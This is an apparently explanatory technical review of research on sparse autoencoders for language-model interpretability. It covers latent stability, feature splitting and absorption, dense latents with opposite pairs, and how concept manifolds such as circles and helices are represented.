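To test the effect of the data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One pair of collections split the datasets by whether they were built from Wikipedia, and another pair split them at random. Any two SAEs for the same embedding model shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Agreement was far lower for PCA, at most 15% and typically about 1%.

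PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate axes that have similar variance. It is more informative to compare with SAEs trained twice on the same data with different seeds. The match between those runs was 87% at 4,096 latents and 54% at 32,768, and the dictionary size in this experiment falls between the two. Some of the disagreement between datasets would therefore have occurred even if the data had not changed. Latents that were common in both datasets were again the most likely to match.

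The researchers also compared the two embedding models. Their vectors have different dimensions, so only the activations are comparable. At a correlation of 0.7, the largest SAEs shared about 11,000 latents, or 8%. One of these fires on trade tariffs and protectionism, another on half-angle identities in trigonometry.

### Do lost parents return?

The two theories conflict most directly over hierarchies. Peng and colleagues describe three stages, which one can apply to a family made up of "dog", "labrador" and "poodle":

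1. With one latent for the family, the SAE learns mostly the dog direction with a little of each breed mixed in. This latent fires on all dogs.
2. With two latents, it learns "dog plus labrador" and "dog plus poodle". No latent fires on all dogs.
3. With three latents, it can learn "dog", "labrador" and "poodle" separately, so the dog latent returns.

They call the mixtures molecules. The first stage is consistent with Dorrell's result about a child with no latent of its own. The disagreement is about the third stage, which an L1 penalty rules out.

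Words that start with the letter "a" seem to go through all three stages. For Gemini, the researchers chose the latent in each SAE that best detected these words. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which this latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | Limit on active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
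| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. Their directions still contained some of the "a" direction, as expected of molecules. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents seems to be a different kind of molecule. It fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which had a separate latent in the largest SAE.

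These decompositions treat the latents of the largest SAE as the atoms, so they cannot show whether those latents are also mixtures. There is independent evidence that they are less mixed than the latents of a smaller SAE. The median cosine similarity among the latents for beginnings with "a" was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.01 in the one with 131,072, which suggests that these latents no longer share a common component in the larger SAE.

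However, the largest SAE has more latents than the middle one and also allows more of them to be active. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too low a limit on active latents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that parents survive when enough latents are allowed to be active than that they return because the dictionary has grown.

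The right limit is still hard to choose. Raising it to 128 in the SAE with 4,096 latents preserved the parents but reduced the share of latents that matched in every larger SAE from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

The worked example shows how a fixed limit can give a different result from an L1 penalty. Suppose some labrador texts have the vector (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), because the labrador feature is stronger in them. The table gives the squared reconstruction error of each dictionary when activations cannot be negative.

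| Dictionary | (1, 1), one active latent | (1, 2), one active latent | (1, 1), two active latents | (1, 2), two active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The absorbed dictionary is better for both kinds of text if only one latent may be active, but the true dictionary is better if two may be active, because the absorbed one cannot represent (1, 2) without a negative activation. A TopK SAE incurs no penalty for using a second latent within its limit.

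An L1 penalty still favours absorption in this case. A partly absorbed dictionary with δ = 0.5 reconstructs both kinds of text perfectly, and its total activation is lower than the true dictionary's, at 1.62 instead of 2 for (1, 1) and 2.24 instead of 3 for (1, 2). A TopK SAE's objective would not favour either dictionary if two latents were allowed. To exclude partial absorption, the hierarchical theorem of Peng and colleagues requires all combinations of strengths to occur, including a very strong child with a very weak parent.

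The two theories are therefore compatible. Parents should not return under an L1 penalty, but they can under a high enough fixed limit if parent and child vary separately. Neither paper compares the two objectives on the same activation vectors. The evidence for Dorrell's condition comes from the residual stream of GPT-2, while the evidence for atomic features comes only from embedding models. An embedding summarises a whole text, so it may represent broad categories more distinctly than the vector for a single token does. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

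For the embedding models, category recovery generally improved with size. The researchers used three hierarchies with known answers: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that detected it best on half of the data, then tested them on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average detection was best in one of the two largest SAEs. The result for cities depended on embedding questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no SAE reliably detected the continent from the city's name alone.

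Leask, Bussmann and colleagues are more sceptical of SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). One reason is feature composition, in which a latent represents a combination such as "red triangle" instead of "red" or "triangle". Like an absorbed latent, it reduces the activity needed to represent an input, even though redness and triangles often occur apart.

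The theory of atomic features does not remove this doubt. Its recovery principle covers SAEs with fewer latents than the network has features, and its uniqueness theorem permits larger dictionaries with extra directions. The extra latents could therefore represent combinations. Nobody knows the true number of features, so we cannot use an SAE's size to tell whether its latents are atoms or combinations. The tests support a core of latents that recur across sizes and datasets, but they do not establish a complete and unique list.

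### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Developers can change the training so that parent latents are useful from the start, instead of waiting for them to return. Matryoshka SAEs divide the latents into groups and train the first group to reconstruct the input alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. Suppose the first group contains a dog latent and a later group contains a labrador latent. For the labrador vector (1, 1), the first group alone has a squared error of 1 if the dog latent fires and 2 if it does not. The loss therefore rises when the dog latent fails to fire on a labrador, even if a later latent could supply the missing dog component.

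*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also assigns each later latent either to a parent in an earlier group or to none. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does. A bad assignment could leave a child dead because its parent rarely fires, so training periodically moves dead children to parents with more error left to explain.

Cao and colleagues compared four designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had much less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activation vectors better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. A design based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than TopK. The main drawback of Tree SAEs is their large number of dead latents, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

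In such a design, the architecture guarantees that a child fires only with its parent, so this pattern is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network. The pattern can also mislead in an ordinary SAE. Under the usual test, one latent is the parent of another if it is active nearly whenever the other is. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that fires on words such as "today" and "morning". Its children under this test include a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fires weakly on those words. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens and without a clear meaning, passed as the parent of many unrelated latents.

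Cao and colleagues therefore add a second test. They train a linear probe to detect when the child fires, then check whether the parent's and child's directions are both among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, but some pairs in the Tree SAEs' own trees still failed.

This also matters for the atomic theory. In the largest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs, including chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". They identified the pairs only by how often the latents fire together. They ignored weak activations and required the parent to be at least five times as common on the child's inputs as overall, which should exclude most errors of the two kinds above. But they did not check the pairs with probes, so some parents may have little to do with their children.

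## Why do some latents fire on a large share of inputs?

Some latents fire on a large share of inputs partly because a network holds certain information at nearly every token, such as the token's position in the sentence, and an SAE has no sparse way to represent it. But researchers have explained fewer than half of these latents.

A dense latent is one that fires on more than 10% of tokens, such as the false parent described by Cao and colleagues, which is active on about 20%. Dense latents are surprising because training is supposed to produce sparse ones. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 active per token, the average latent fires on 0.4% of tokens, yet some fire on 10 to 50%.

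The limit of 64 applies only to the number of latents active at once, so a single latent can still fire on a large share of inputs. The question is why one latent is useful on so many tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest latents in several SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top two are the same in every SAE. One fires more as the text goes on and is active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fires more towards the beginning and is active on about 35%. Next are a latent for the first token of the text, active on about 30% of tokens, and one for repetition, active on about 20%. These last two have clear meanings only when they fire most strongly. A random sample of the tokens on which they fire looks unrelated to either label.

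### A training artefact or a dense signal?

Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training. The ten densest latents in GPT-2 often included two with nearly opposite directions, and the less dense of the two never had a clear meaning. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* conjectures that training had failed to find the best solution, and that the less dense latent merely cancels activations that the other should not have had. In *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, an online discussion, a developer of JumpReLU SAEs guessed that replacing the penalty on the number of active latents with an L1 penalty would eliminate dense latents, but had not checked.

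The other explanation is that the network's own features are dense. For example, a model must track the length of the sentence so far to predict a full stop, and this length matters at every token.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of MLP blocks instead of rebuilding its own input. Six had a plausible interpretation, such as commas, newlines or places where a sentence is unlikely to end. According to the report, researchers had often assumed that dense features were noise. The transcoder had 30 million features, which should have been enough to split the dense ones into narrower ones. Because they were not split, the researchers suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people can find plausible interpretations for many things.

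### Removing the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested the two explanations on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

1. They trained a TopK SAE and found its dense latents.
2. From every activation vector, they removed the part that lies in the subspace spanned by these latents.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. As a control, they repeated steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that were not dense.

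The new SAE had hardly any dense latents, while the control still had many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have formed them in the remaining space. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within the first 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

A comparison between layers also suggests that dense latents reflect a real signal. For each layer of Gemma, Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. These subspaces were similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, even though each layer has its own SAE. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen non-dense latents showed almost no similarity between layers.

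The experiments show that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activation vectors, but not that the features in that part are dense. If many sparse features lie in a small subspace, a latent that responds to a mixture of them will also fire often, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. The control is also imperfect because it matched the number of latents removed but not the amount of variation. Removing the dense latents probably took away more variation, since they are active far more often.

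### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues found that the opposite latents in GPT-2 are part of a general pattern. They measured it with an antipodality score. For latent i, the score is

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e and d are the encoder and decoder directions. If another latent has cosine similarities of −0.95 and −0.96 with latent i, the score is 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found no such duplicates.

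The score rises steeply with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together. Each pair therefore covers a single line, with one latent for each half.

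Dorrell derives such pairs from the training objective. Suppose the data vary along only one line, so that each input is a number x. A direction of length one can then only be +1 or −1. To reconstruct x exactly from an offset c, the cheapest code uses the positive latent at strength x − c when x is above c, and the negative latent at strength c − x when x is below it. The total L1 penalty is

Σᵢ |xᵢ − c|

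and the rest follows from choosing the best c:

1. Raising c by a small amount lowers the penalty for every input above c and raises it equally for every other input. This pays off as long as more than half of the inputs are above c.
2. By the same reasoning, lowering c pays off as long as more than half of the inputs are below it. The best offset is therefore the median.
3. If x equals its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the minimum is the median. No input lies below the offset, so one latent is enough.
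4. If x is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is above the minimum too. Inputs then lie on both sides of the offset, and the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

For example, let x be the number of tokens since the start of a nine-token sentence, so x runs from 0 to 8. The table shows the loss for three offsets.

| Offset | Tokens on which the "late" latent (+1) fires | Tokens on which the "early" latent (−1) fires | Sum of activations |
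|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 (the median) | 4 | 4 | 20 |

With the best offset, each latent fires on 44% of tokens. One grows stronger towards the end of the sentence and the other towards the beginning, much like the two densest latents in GPT-2. If x is instead 0 on six tokens and 1, 2 and 3 on the other three, the median is 0, and a single latent represents x with a total activation of 6. An offset of 1 would raise the total to 9, because the six tokens where x is 0 would then activate the negative latent.

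The median also explains the upper end of the observed range. At most half of the inputs can lie on each side of it, so neither latent can fire on more than 50% of inputs. Many dense latents stay well below this limit, perhaps because leaving small deviations out of the code lowers the total loss when the penalty is strong. If both latents were off within one token of the median, each would fire on only 33% of tokens.

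Dorrell proves that two latents are always enough for data on a line, so an unusual cluster of very high values does not require a latent of its own. In a test with ten latents, only two ended up active, and their activations matched the prediction.

The theory fits some SAEs better than others. The derivation assumes an L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues found pairs in SAEs that limit the number of active latents. A fixed penalty for each active latent also favours an offset in the middle if most values cluster there, because the SAE can keep both latents inactive on those inputs with little error. If the values are evenly spread, this advantage can disappear. In the nine-token sentence, suppose the loss is the squared error plus 2 for each active latent. An offset of 1 with a single latent then gives a total loss of 14, the same as an offset of 4 with a pair. Real activation vectors also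 vary in many dimensions, and a single offset has to work for all of them.

Even so, opposite pairs can be the best solution under an L1 penalty, so the derivation weakens the case for calling them a failure of training. The line comes from the data, and the SAE represents it with two opposite latents because its activations cannot be negative. The dense features in Anthropic's transcoder did not form such pairs. Even the two with the most nearly opposite meanings, for likely and unlikely ends of sentences, had a similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic argues that there is no reason to expect pairs, because transcoder features represent transformations from input to output.

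### What changes when activations can be negative

If activations can be negative, one latent can cover the whole line. In the example, it would run from −4 at the start of the sentence to 4 at the end, and a second latent in the opposite direction would add nothing. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs with AbsTopK, the design that also made codes more stable on Pythia in Nelson and colleagues' tests. But the single latent is still dense. In the example, it is active on eight of the nine tokens, twice as many as either latent in the pair.

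An SAE with signed activations can represent two opposite features with one latent. If a fraction p of all features come in opposite pairs, it needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as a non-negative SAE. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with an SAE whose latents can each fire in either direction. On artificial data made of two-way contrasts, it did as well as a non-negative SAE with twice as many latents.

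They then trained SAEs on three kinds of activation vector from each of two language models. In three of the six cases, 16,384 signed latents reconstructed the vectors at least as well as 32,768 non-negative ones at every sparsity level that both covered. In the other three, they did almost as well. The share of signed latents that were substantially active in both directions ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the size of the SAE.

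These figures measure reconstruction, not what the latents mean. A latent that fires in both directions may represent opposite ends of one contrast, as in the case study by Zhu and colleagues, or two unrelated properties that happen to lie on the same line.

### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes. They used SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2.

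| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text in all layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of changes after steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
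| Nullspace | Parts of the vector that barely affect which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions with the least effect on the output | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to other words | The word's class predicts whether the latent fires, with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
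| Principal component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Usually one opposite pair |

The tests differ in strength. A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of a latent's variation unexplained, but the researchers also looked at examples. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that they had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries rather than the newline character.

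The best evidence that the model uses a dense latent comes from the nullspace class. Just before Gemma computes its scores for the next token, RMSNorm rescales the activation vector to a fixed size. Suppose the vector has a component of length 3 that affects the scores and a perpendicular component of length 4 that does not. The total length is 5, so rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, it would be 1. A model can therefore shrink all its scores, and so become less certain, by writing to a direction that has no direct effect on them.

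Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the information along each latent's direction and measuring the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. This lowered the entropy for one pair of latents, and the change was much larger than for 50 randomly chosen latents. When they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed, most of the effect disappeared, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Some other latents in the class had no noticeable effect on entropy, so their function is still unknown.

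The alphabet latents show that a dense latent can have a simple meaning. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Others are more specific, such as a latent for "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. Of the 114 alphabet latents in the last layer, only 21 are dense, which may be another case of feature splitting.

Sun and colleagues found that one pair of dense latents usually reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents lie largely outside even the first five. The pair has no obvious meaning, and it persists when the sparsity or size of the SAE changes. These results only partly support an earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, which reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. Such alignment would make them little more than a version of PCA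 inside the SAE.

The six classes cover less than half of all dense latents. Some latents pass two tests, and the researchers chose the cutoffs mainly to give an overview. Only the steering and entropy experiments change the model's activations. The other tests measure what a latent correlates with or what its weights would promote, so a latent could pass them without playing the corresponding role in the model.

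### Latents that follow the current topic

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, and an opposite pair often switches which latent is active when the topic changes. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 form such a pair. They seem to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To find out whether these directions affect what Gemma writes, Sun and colleagues ran a steering experiment:

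1. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in the pair had fired for at least five tokens in a row.
2. Gemma then continued the text three times: once without steering, once steered towards the first latent and once towards the second. To steer, they removed the pair's line from the activation vector and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text.
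3. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or whether this was unclear.

When steering changed the verdict, they counted how often it changed in the intended direction. If the direction made no difference, this should happen about half the time. For some pairs it happened much more often, in 81.5% of cases for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12.

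The researchers then repeated the judging with phrases from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For latents 7541 and 2009, the judge could not decide in 4% of cases with phrases from the same text and in 71% with phrases from other texts. Across the 11 highest-scoring pairs, these rates were 2 to 5% and 53 to 80%, respectively.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line works like a register, a fixed place where the model tracks the current topic. The steering results support this, because the same direction brought up different, specific topics in different texts. The contrast between 4% and 71% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about a casino will naturally resemble phrases from the same article more than phrases about healthcare, even if the latent has one abstract meaning in both texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such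 a meaning, which might be something like "the main subject, as opposed to a side issue" and would stay the same as the subject varies.

### A line or a subspace, but rarely a fixed meaning

For the context-binding and entropy pairs, the evidence identifies a line and shows that moving the activation vector along it changes the output. The point where the line splits into two latents is less meaningful. In the nine-token sentence, the boundary between "early" and "late" falls at position 4 only because 4 is the median. An SAE trained on longer sentences would put the boundary elsewhere, even though the network had not changed. It is therefore safer to measure the activation vector's position along the whole line, as Sun and colleagues did in their position tests, than to check whether a latent fires.

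Even the line can be uncertain when several dense features are on at once. Sparsity then gives little reason to prefer one set of axes over a rotated one, so the dense latents may span the right subspace without matching any of the features in it. Sentence and paragraph latents may be an example. Distance from the last full stop is correlated with distance from the last newline, and latents that track one often track the other too. Sun and colleagues think some of these latents may be mixtures of both features.

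Comparisons between training runs support this. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained with different seeds learn largely the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern among unstable latents, most of which fire rarely. Song and colleagues found close agreement between runs for latents active on more than about 3% of tokens. Many of those latents are not dense, however, so the average agreement could be high even if a few dense latents are unstable.

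Alphabet latents are the clearest case of a dense direction with a fixed meaning, because their weights promote or suppress the same letter in every text. A label for a context-binding latent that is based on one text can be wrong for another.

### Should training penalise dense latents?

The case for removing dense latents is that they make SAEs harder to use. Suppose that 100 of 16,384 latents each fire on 20% of tokens. If an average of 80 latents are active per token, these 100 account for 20 of them, or a quarter. Anyone explaining what the model is doing on a given token has to account for them.

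Standard interpretability tests barely reflect the problem because they average over randomly chosen latents, and these 100 make up only 0.6% of the dictionary. In a Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that such averages can therefore be misleading. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes changing the sparsity penalty to discourage latents from firing too often.

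A reader replied that frequent latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's real features. In the sentence example, a frequency penalty could replace the "early" and "late" latents with separate latents for positions 0 and 1, positions 2 and 3, and so on. Each would be rarer and easier to label, but nothing in the dictionary would show that the network represents position as a single running measure.

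Sun and colleagues also object to such penalties, although one of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, helped develop this penalty. They would prefer methods that set aside part of the SAE for dense subspaces. Their ablation experiment supports their position when a dense latent represents a dense signal. But if the latent is a noisy mixture of sparse features, splitting it would be an improvement, and we can't yet reliably tell the two cases apart.

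## What if a concept is a curve or a plane instead of a direction?

If a concept is a curve or a plane, many sets of latents can represent it equally well. The subspace that contains the concept may be identifiable even though the individual latents are not. In the best-known example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels et al. still treat an activation vector as a sparse sum of features, but question whether every feature is a single direction.

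One number, the angle, gives a point's position on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. A single latent along (1, 0) records only the cosine of the angle, which is the same for two different points.

### Many ways to cover a circle

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents could all reconstruct the circle, and the loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew. The table shows why, assuming evenly spaced latents and a circle of radius 1. Its middle columns also assume that the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly.

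| Latents | Share of the circle on which each fires | Average sum of activations | Average squared error if only one latent may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 8% | 1.01 | 0.006 |

If the points are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged, so there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries of each size. Concepts that vary continuously, such as hue, leave the most freedom to rotate the latents. The days of the week leave less, because they have only seven values. If each day were a single point, an L1 penalty would favour seven latents aimed exactly at the days.

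Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove two related results for features with any number of dimensions. The first concerns a feature with d dimensions when at most k latents may be active, with k below d. To keep the error below ε for all points of length t, a dictionary needs at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on ε. For a circle and one active latent, this bound doubles each time the permitted error halves. For a four-dimensional feature it grows eightfold. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough, provided that activations can be negative.

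The second result is that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even when a basis is available and every code is optimal. As in Dorrell's argument about rays, a single latent pointing in the direction of the input incurs a smaller penalty than several latents that sum to the input. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs.

### Sums of points on shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the usual weighted sum of directions with a sum of points on shapes:

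x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

Each mᵢ is a point on a different low-dimensional shape, or manifold, and only a few shapes are active for any one input. If every shape is a ray, the model reduces to x = Az with non-negative strengths. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold model to make the question precise, but do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a shape:

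- In **capture**, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the shape, and the group has no more latents than the shape's subspace has dimensions.
- In **shattering**, each latent covers its own patch, and moving along the shape switches from one latent to the next.
- In **dilution**, several latents fire at each point and the active set changes gradually, so that patches overlap but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

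Their main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose the shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's directions span that subspace, and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). If the SAE reconstructs every point on the shape with error at most λ, then an idealised decoder captures the shape with error at most proportional to λ. The idealised decoder computes the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's encoder.

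These conditions nearly assume the theorem's conclusion. For a plane, coherence must be below 1/3, but among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. A single spare direction in the plane therefore violates the condition, and the same holds in higher dimensions. An opposite pair of directions also violates it, and SAEs often need such pairs because their activations cannot be negative. The theorem describes dictionaries with no directions left over for covering patches, but it does not show that training produces one.

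### Known shapes, and shapes in Llama

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and added four shapes together for each input. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active. To measure how well an SAE captured a shape, they picked a few latents whose directions best fit the shape and calculated how much of its variation these latents alone reproduced.

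The score was highest when about four latents could be active. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired on every point. Four is also the number of active shapes, but the shapes have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them fully takes ten or eleven coordinates. With only one active latent per shape, the latents of a group can rarely fire together, so even the best-scoring setting probably doesn't capture the shapes fully. The benchmark is also fairly easy in one respect, because the subspaces have only 126 dimensions in total and would fit into the space without superposition.

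Bhalla and colleagues tested a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, using layer 19 and sentences in which one quantity varies, such as "They are 40 years old." The activation vectors for temperatures and ages formed roughly a line, those for days a circle, and those for years a helix. They also trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens. As more latents were chosen, the share of a shape's variation they reproduced kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the shape's dimensions, then levelled off. Because activations are non-negative, each axis may need a pair of latents, which can explain needing about twice as many latents as dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute each shape across more latents than it needs.

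Many of the latents for years fire on years with the same last digit, while others respond to the decade. Both are sensible properties, and a model may well compute with them separately, so a latent for "years that end in 7" is not obviously a fragment of a better feature.

Steering experiments show that position on a shape affects the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each range of values, marked evenly spaced points between neighbouring averages, and shifted the vector of a single prompt to each point in turn. As they moved along the temperature shape, for example, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Dalili and Mahdavi found that moving around a ring of months in Mistral-7B, another language model, changes its predictions about the calendar. Both experiments are evidence for the subspace and the order of points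 within it, but neither depends on a particular choice of axes.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

If a shape is spread over many latents, one can try to reassemble it after training. Latents with similar directions are an obvious place to start, but two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and so may latents that cover distant parts of a circle. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it fires and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

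p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling J_ij measures whether latents i and j fire together more or less often than expected given the other latents. If two latents fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, their coupling is zero.

Capture should produce positive couplings within a group of latents, because they fire together. Shattering should produce negative couplings, because latents for different patches don't fire together, and dilution should produce both. An algorithm then looks for groups with strong couplings of either sign. Mutually exclusive categories, such as dog breeds, would also have negative couplings without lying on a curve, so the method also checks whether the activations in each group vary along only a few dimensions.

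On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. On Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. In a small comparison with three latents from each of three known shapes, Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the shapes well, but cosine similarity between directions did not.

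Grouping becomes less reliable when the shapes tend to occur together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested two other grouping methods based on firing statistics on a similar collection of artificial shapes. For independent shapes, grouping raised the share of variation recovered from 0.36 to 0.60 with the first method and 0.65 with the second. For correlated shapes, the scores were 0.41 and 0.59. The second method, which was more robust, resembles the Ising model in that it measures the relationship between each pair of latents while accounting for the rest. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried Ising-style couplings on vision models, without much success. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call such grouping a workaround.

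### Do extra latents pile up on common shapes?

Covering a shape more finely uses latents that could have represented rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Let pᵢ be the density of feature i, and let Lᵢ(n) be the loss that remains on that feature when the SAE gives it n latents. An SAE with N latents then minimises

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

This assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces, which rules out absorption.

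A feature that is a single direction needs only one latent, so an SAE would find the N most common features of this kind. For a curved shape, the loss may keep falling as n^(−β). If the density of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. When β is above α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. When β is below α, it grows only as

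N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. Even one shape can greatly reduce the number of features found if it is common enough. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a shape, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

SAEs trained on hollow spheres behaved roughly this way. On spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. But when the vectors also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, and think this result is probably the best argument against there being a serious problem in practice.

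The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU latent fires when a vector's projection onto the latent's direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within 26 degrees of its direction for vectors of length 1, within 63 degrees for vectors of length 2, and never for vectors of length 0.5. So it cannot cover the same narrow patch at every length. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so length matters much less, and its latents might still cover a shape in narrow patches. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divide the space around the days of the week by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divide it along straight boundaries.

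It is unclear how much real SAEs waste latents this way. If many latents covered one shape, their directions should be very close together. Michaud and colleagues found few latents that close in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. An SAE trained on InceptionV1, an image classifier, had many more close pairs, though some may just be duplicates.

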